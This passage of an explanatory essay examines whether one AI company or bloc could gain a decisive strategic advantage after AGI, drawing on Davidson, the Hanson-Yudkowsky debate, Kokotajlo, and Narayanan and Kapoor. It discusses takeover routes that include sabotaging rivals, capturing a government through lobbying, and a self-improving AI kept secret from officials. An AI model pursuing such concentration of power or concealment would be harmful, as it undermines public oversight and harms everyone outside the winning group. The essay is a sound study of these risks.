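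Suppose an American company can earn $10 million by selling a robot design to a German manufacturer, and other German companies would gain $50 million by learning from it. The seller has no reason to refuse, even though the sale reduces America's lead. To protect that lead, the US government would have to ban the sale or make Germany pay for what its other companies learn. Davidson also expects most of the new robots to be built outside the United States, where most of the world's factories and workers are.

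He thinks a country would make such an effort mainly if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy, or if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

His last objection is that a bloc could split in the same way it formed. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join. Davidson doubts that this would prevent a bloc from forming, because a shared ideology might hold it together and a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. The point about governments does not apply to an alliance of several countries, which has no such authority over its members.

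Even a country that outgrew the others might lose its lead when it ran out of new technology to discover. Forethought suggests that it could make the lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output might be able to claim 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, but it is unclear whether it could claim a larger share.

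### One company's race to build factories

In Davidson's single-company version, the company first wins a monopoly on frontier models. It might automate its AI research before anyone else, then protect its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all the world's mental work, adjusted for quality.

The company would still need machines, buildings and vehicles. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times the annual output of $100 trillion. No company could buy most of that, so the company would have to build factories and robots that could make more factories and robots. It would also have to overtake everyone else before a rival developed equally good AI.

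Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months to grow it. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion ($1 trillion × 2⁹), which would be 56 per cent of the world total if everyone else's capital stayed the same. But he estimates that capital would take about a year to double just after AGI.

| Capital doubles every | After nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
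|---|---|---|
| Month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2 years 2 months |
| Year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

The speed at which a company's capital doubles matters much more than the starting sum. If capital doubled every month, a company that started with $250 billion would pass $400 trillion in 11 months, only two months later than one that started with $1 trillion. A company whose capital took a year to double would have to start with about $238 trillion to pass $400 trillion in nine months.

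Davidson later added a note saying that the nine months should begin after a burst of software progress, in which AI rapidly improves AI, rather than as soon as the company has AGI. The company would then have much more capable AI to design its robots, so he now considers the outcome more plausible. It would still require capital to double far faster than he originally estimated. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is a much milder acceleration than the burst Davidson describes.

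One advantage a company has over a country is that its managers can refuse any sale that would help a rival. Davidson therefore expects diffusion to be less of a problem for a company than for a country with many competing firms.

### Paying for the first trillion

The company would need $1 trillion, or most of it, before its factories could expand by themselves. The earlier cases suggest how long it would take to earn that much:

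| Source | Amount per year | Years to reach $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street's trading revenue in 2025 | $39.6 billion | 25 |
| A saving of 0.5 per cent on Walmart's sales | $3.6 billion | 280 |
| North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts in 2026 | $7.4 billion | 135 |

Jane Street's figure is before costs, and North Korea's includes money that exchanges froze. Better AI could raise all three amounts, but trading profits would be hard to multiply because large trades move prices against the trader. The four trading businesses with known 2025 revenue made a combined $99.9 billion, so a company that captured that much each year would still need ten years, even if other investors kept trading with it.

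Hacking would become less profitable as the thefts grew. To steal $1 trillion, a company would have to repeat the Binance theft about 157 times, and exchanges would delay withdrawals long before then.

Savings on logistics would grow with the company's sales, although competition would force it to pass part of them on to customers. Income from selling AI could grow too, but to keep its monopoly, the company might have to withhold the models that customers would pay most for.

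Investors could supply the money much sooner, because they would be paying for profits the company had yet to earn. If they valued the company at $10 trillion, it could raise $1 trillion by issuing new shares worth a tenth of that. But it would have to convince investors, without alarming governments, that it was likely to dominate the economy.

### Whether one company can advance alone

Even a tiny chance of taking over most industries might attract investors, as the economist Robin Hanson pointed out in 2008 at the start of an online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses an imaginary company, UberTool, that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better ones. When its costs are low enough, it enters most industries and dominates them.

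Hanson thought the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help people develop better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse in public for the first time, along with video conferencing and hypertext. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

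He also argued that people underestimate how much each part of the economy depends on the rest. A small isolated group may become more capable over time, but a group that trades also improves and stays far ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the progress Hanson expected with the Industrial Revolution, when gears led to steam engines and steam engines led to railways.

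*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky, who expected "a fast, local increase in capability" within weeks or hours. He argued that an AI able to redesign itself could replace the community that Engelbart's team had needed. If it could also run its own automated factories, it would no longer have to wait for suppliers.

In one of his examples, digital workers think 10,000 times as fast as people, so 50 minutes gives them almost a year of thinking time. If one group makes its workers 50 per cent faster 50 minutes before anyone else does, it gains about half a year of extra thinking time, which it could use to find another improvement and pull further ahead.

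Yudkowsky accepted that such an advantage would not grow much if most of the research each group used came from outside. So he and Hanson disagree about how much a leading project needs from everyone else. The race between AI developers has so far looked more like what Hanson expected, with three companies trading the lead and open-weight models following within months. But no AI can do all of its developer's research alone, so Yudkowsky's main prediction remains untested.

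### How a short lead could become decisive

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that one company might gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress was gradual. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that, since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology would have been enough to overpower everyone else. At 10 times the speed, a three-year lead would be enough, and at 100 times, a lead of about four months.

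Kokotajlo later acknowledged in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that nobody else has. If its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, they need a year to catch up, but if they speed up to 1,000 a year, they need about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would then need 1,000 secret ideas.

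If every company kept all its ideas secret, the leader's advantage in ideas would grow while its lead in time stayed the same, as in Davidson's formula. But if the leader discovered only 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and took the rest from public research, its rivals could use most of the same ideas. They would speed up almost as much as the leader, and the leader's lead in time would shrink.

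Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of four months to three years would probably be decisive during such rapid progress, and that leads of this length are fairly common. He is less confident that a company could keep a lead for several years. He guesses that a company would probably succeed if it did 30 per cent of the most important research at the start. He and Hanson disagree mainly about whether one company could do so much of the research and keep it secret.

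Secrecy might be easier than it was during the Industrial Revolution, when spies had decades to copy technology from a whole economy. A single company would need to protect its secrets for only a few years. Rivals might also be slow to copy what they could see. If engineers need a year to take apart a robot and copy it, and the leader doubles its robots' performance every month, the copy will be twelve doublings out of date. Rivals with good AI could copy the robot sooner.

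### Why adoption might be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that better AI would not quickly transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They expect the last step to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

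Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, for example, gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and retrained their staff. They had to learn by trying new arrangements in real factories, so a better motor would not have saved them much of that time.

Davidson's company could avoid some of these delays by building its own factories instead of waiting for customers to reorganise theirs, but construction and testing would still take time. Suppose a factory takes 24 months to complete, with 6 months for design, 12 for permits and construction, and 6 for testing. Even if AI made the design instantaneous, the factory would still take 18 months. For capital to double every month, the company would have to remove nearly all of the remaining delay, and do the same for its mines, power stations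 and transport.

Davidson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether people and institutions will continue to limit how fast production can grow. He thinks advanced technology could eventually let physical infrastructure double within weeks. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, rivals would have years to develop similar AI before the leader owned enough factories to outgrow them. A company could still become very rich if adoption were slow, and physical assets that take decades to build can also protect a lead for decades, as Walmart's have.

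### Whether a government would step in

A company that tried to outgrow the world economy would need its government to let it. Forethought expects the company to lobby hard, fight competition cases in court and try to make officials dependent on its services. The courts alone would probably be too slow to stop it within nine months (39 weeks), since the first ruling against Google took 198 weeks. But the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models within hours, and officials could order a company to stop building factories just as quickly.

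The government would have a strong reason to act, because a company with so many factories could make weapons. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a company in private hands. Nationalising it would end the owners' control, but the state would then have the company's AI and factories.

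Officials would have to notice in time. Yudkowsky said that an AI's rapid improvement might take two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of. A company could hide a model in a data centre more easily than hundreds of trillions of dollars' worth of factories, so governments would get their clearest warning during the physical stage of Davidson's scenario.

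A warning helps only if the government is still willing to act on it. Kokotajlo imagines a company taking control of the US government through lobbying and activism, with AI making both more effective. He does not expect the company to fight the United States.

Foreign governments would have fewer ways to stop the company, but some have nuclear weapons. The US economy is already about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot safely dictate to North Korea. A company or country that outgrew the world would therefore lack a decisive strategic advantage unless it could protect itself from nuclear attack. Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of his argument.
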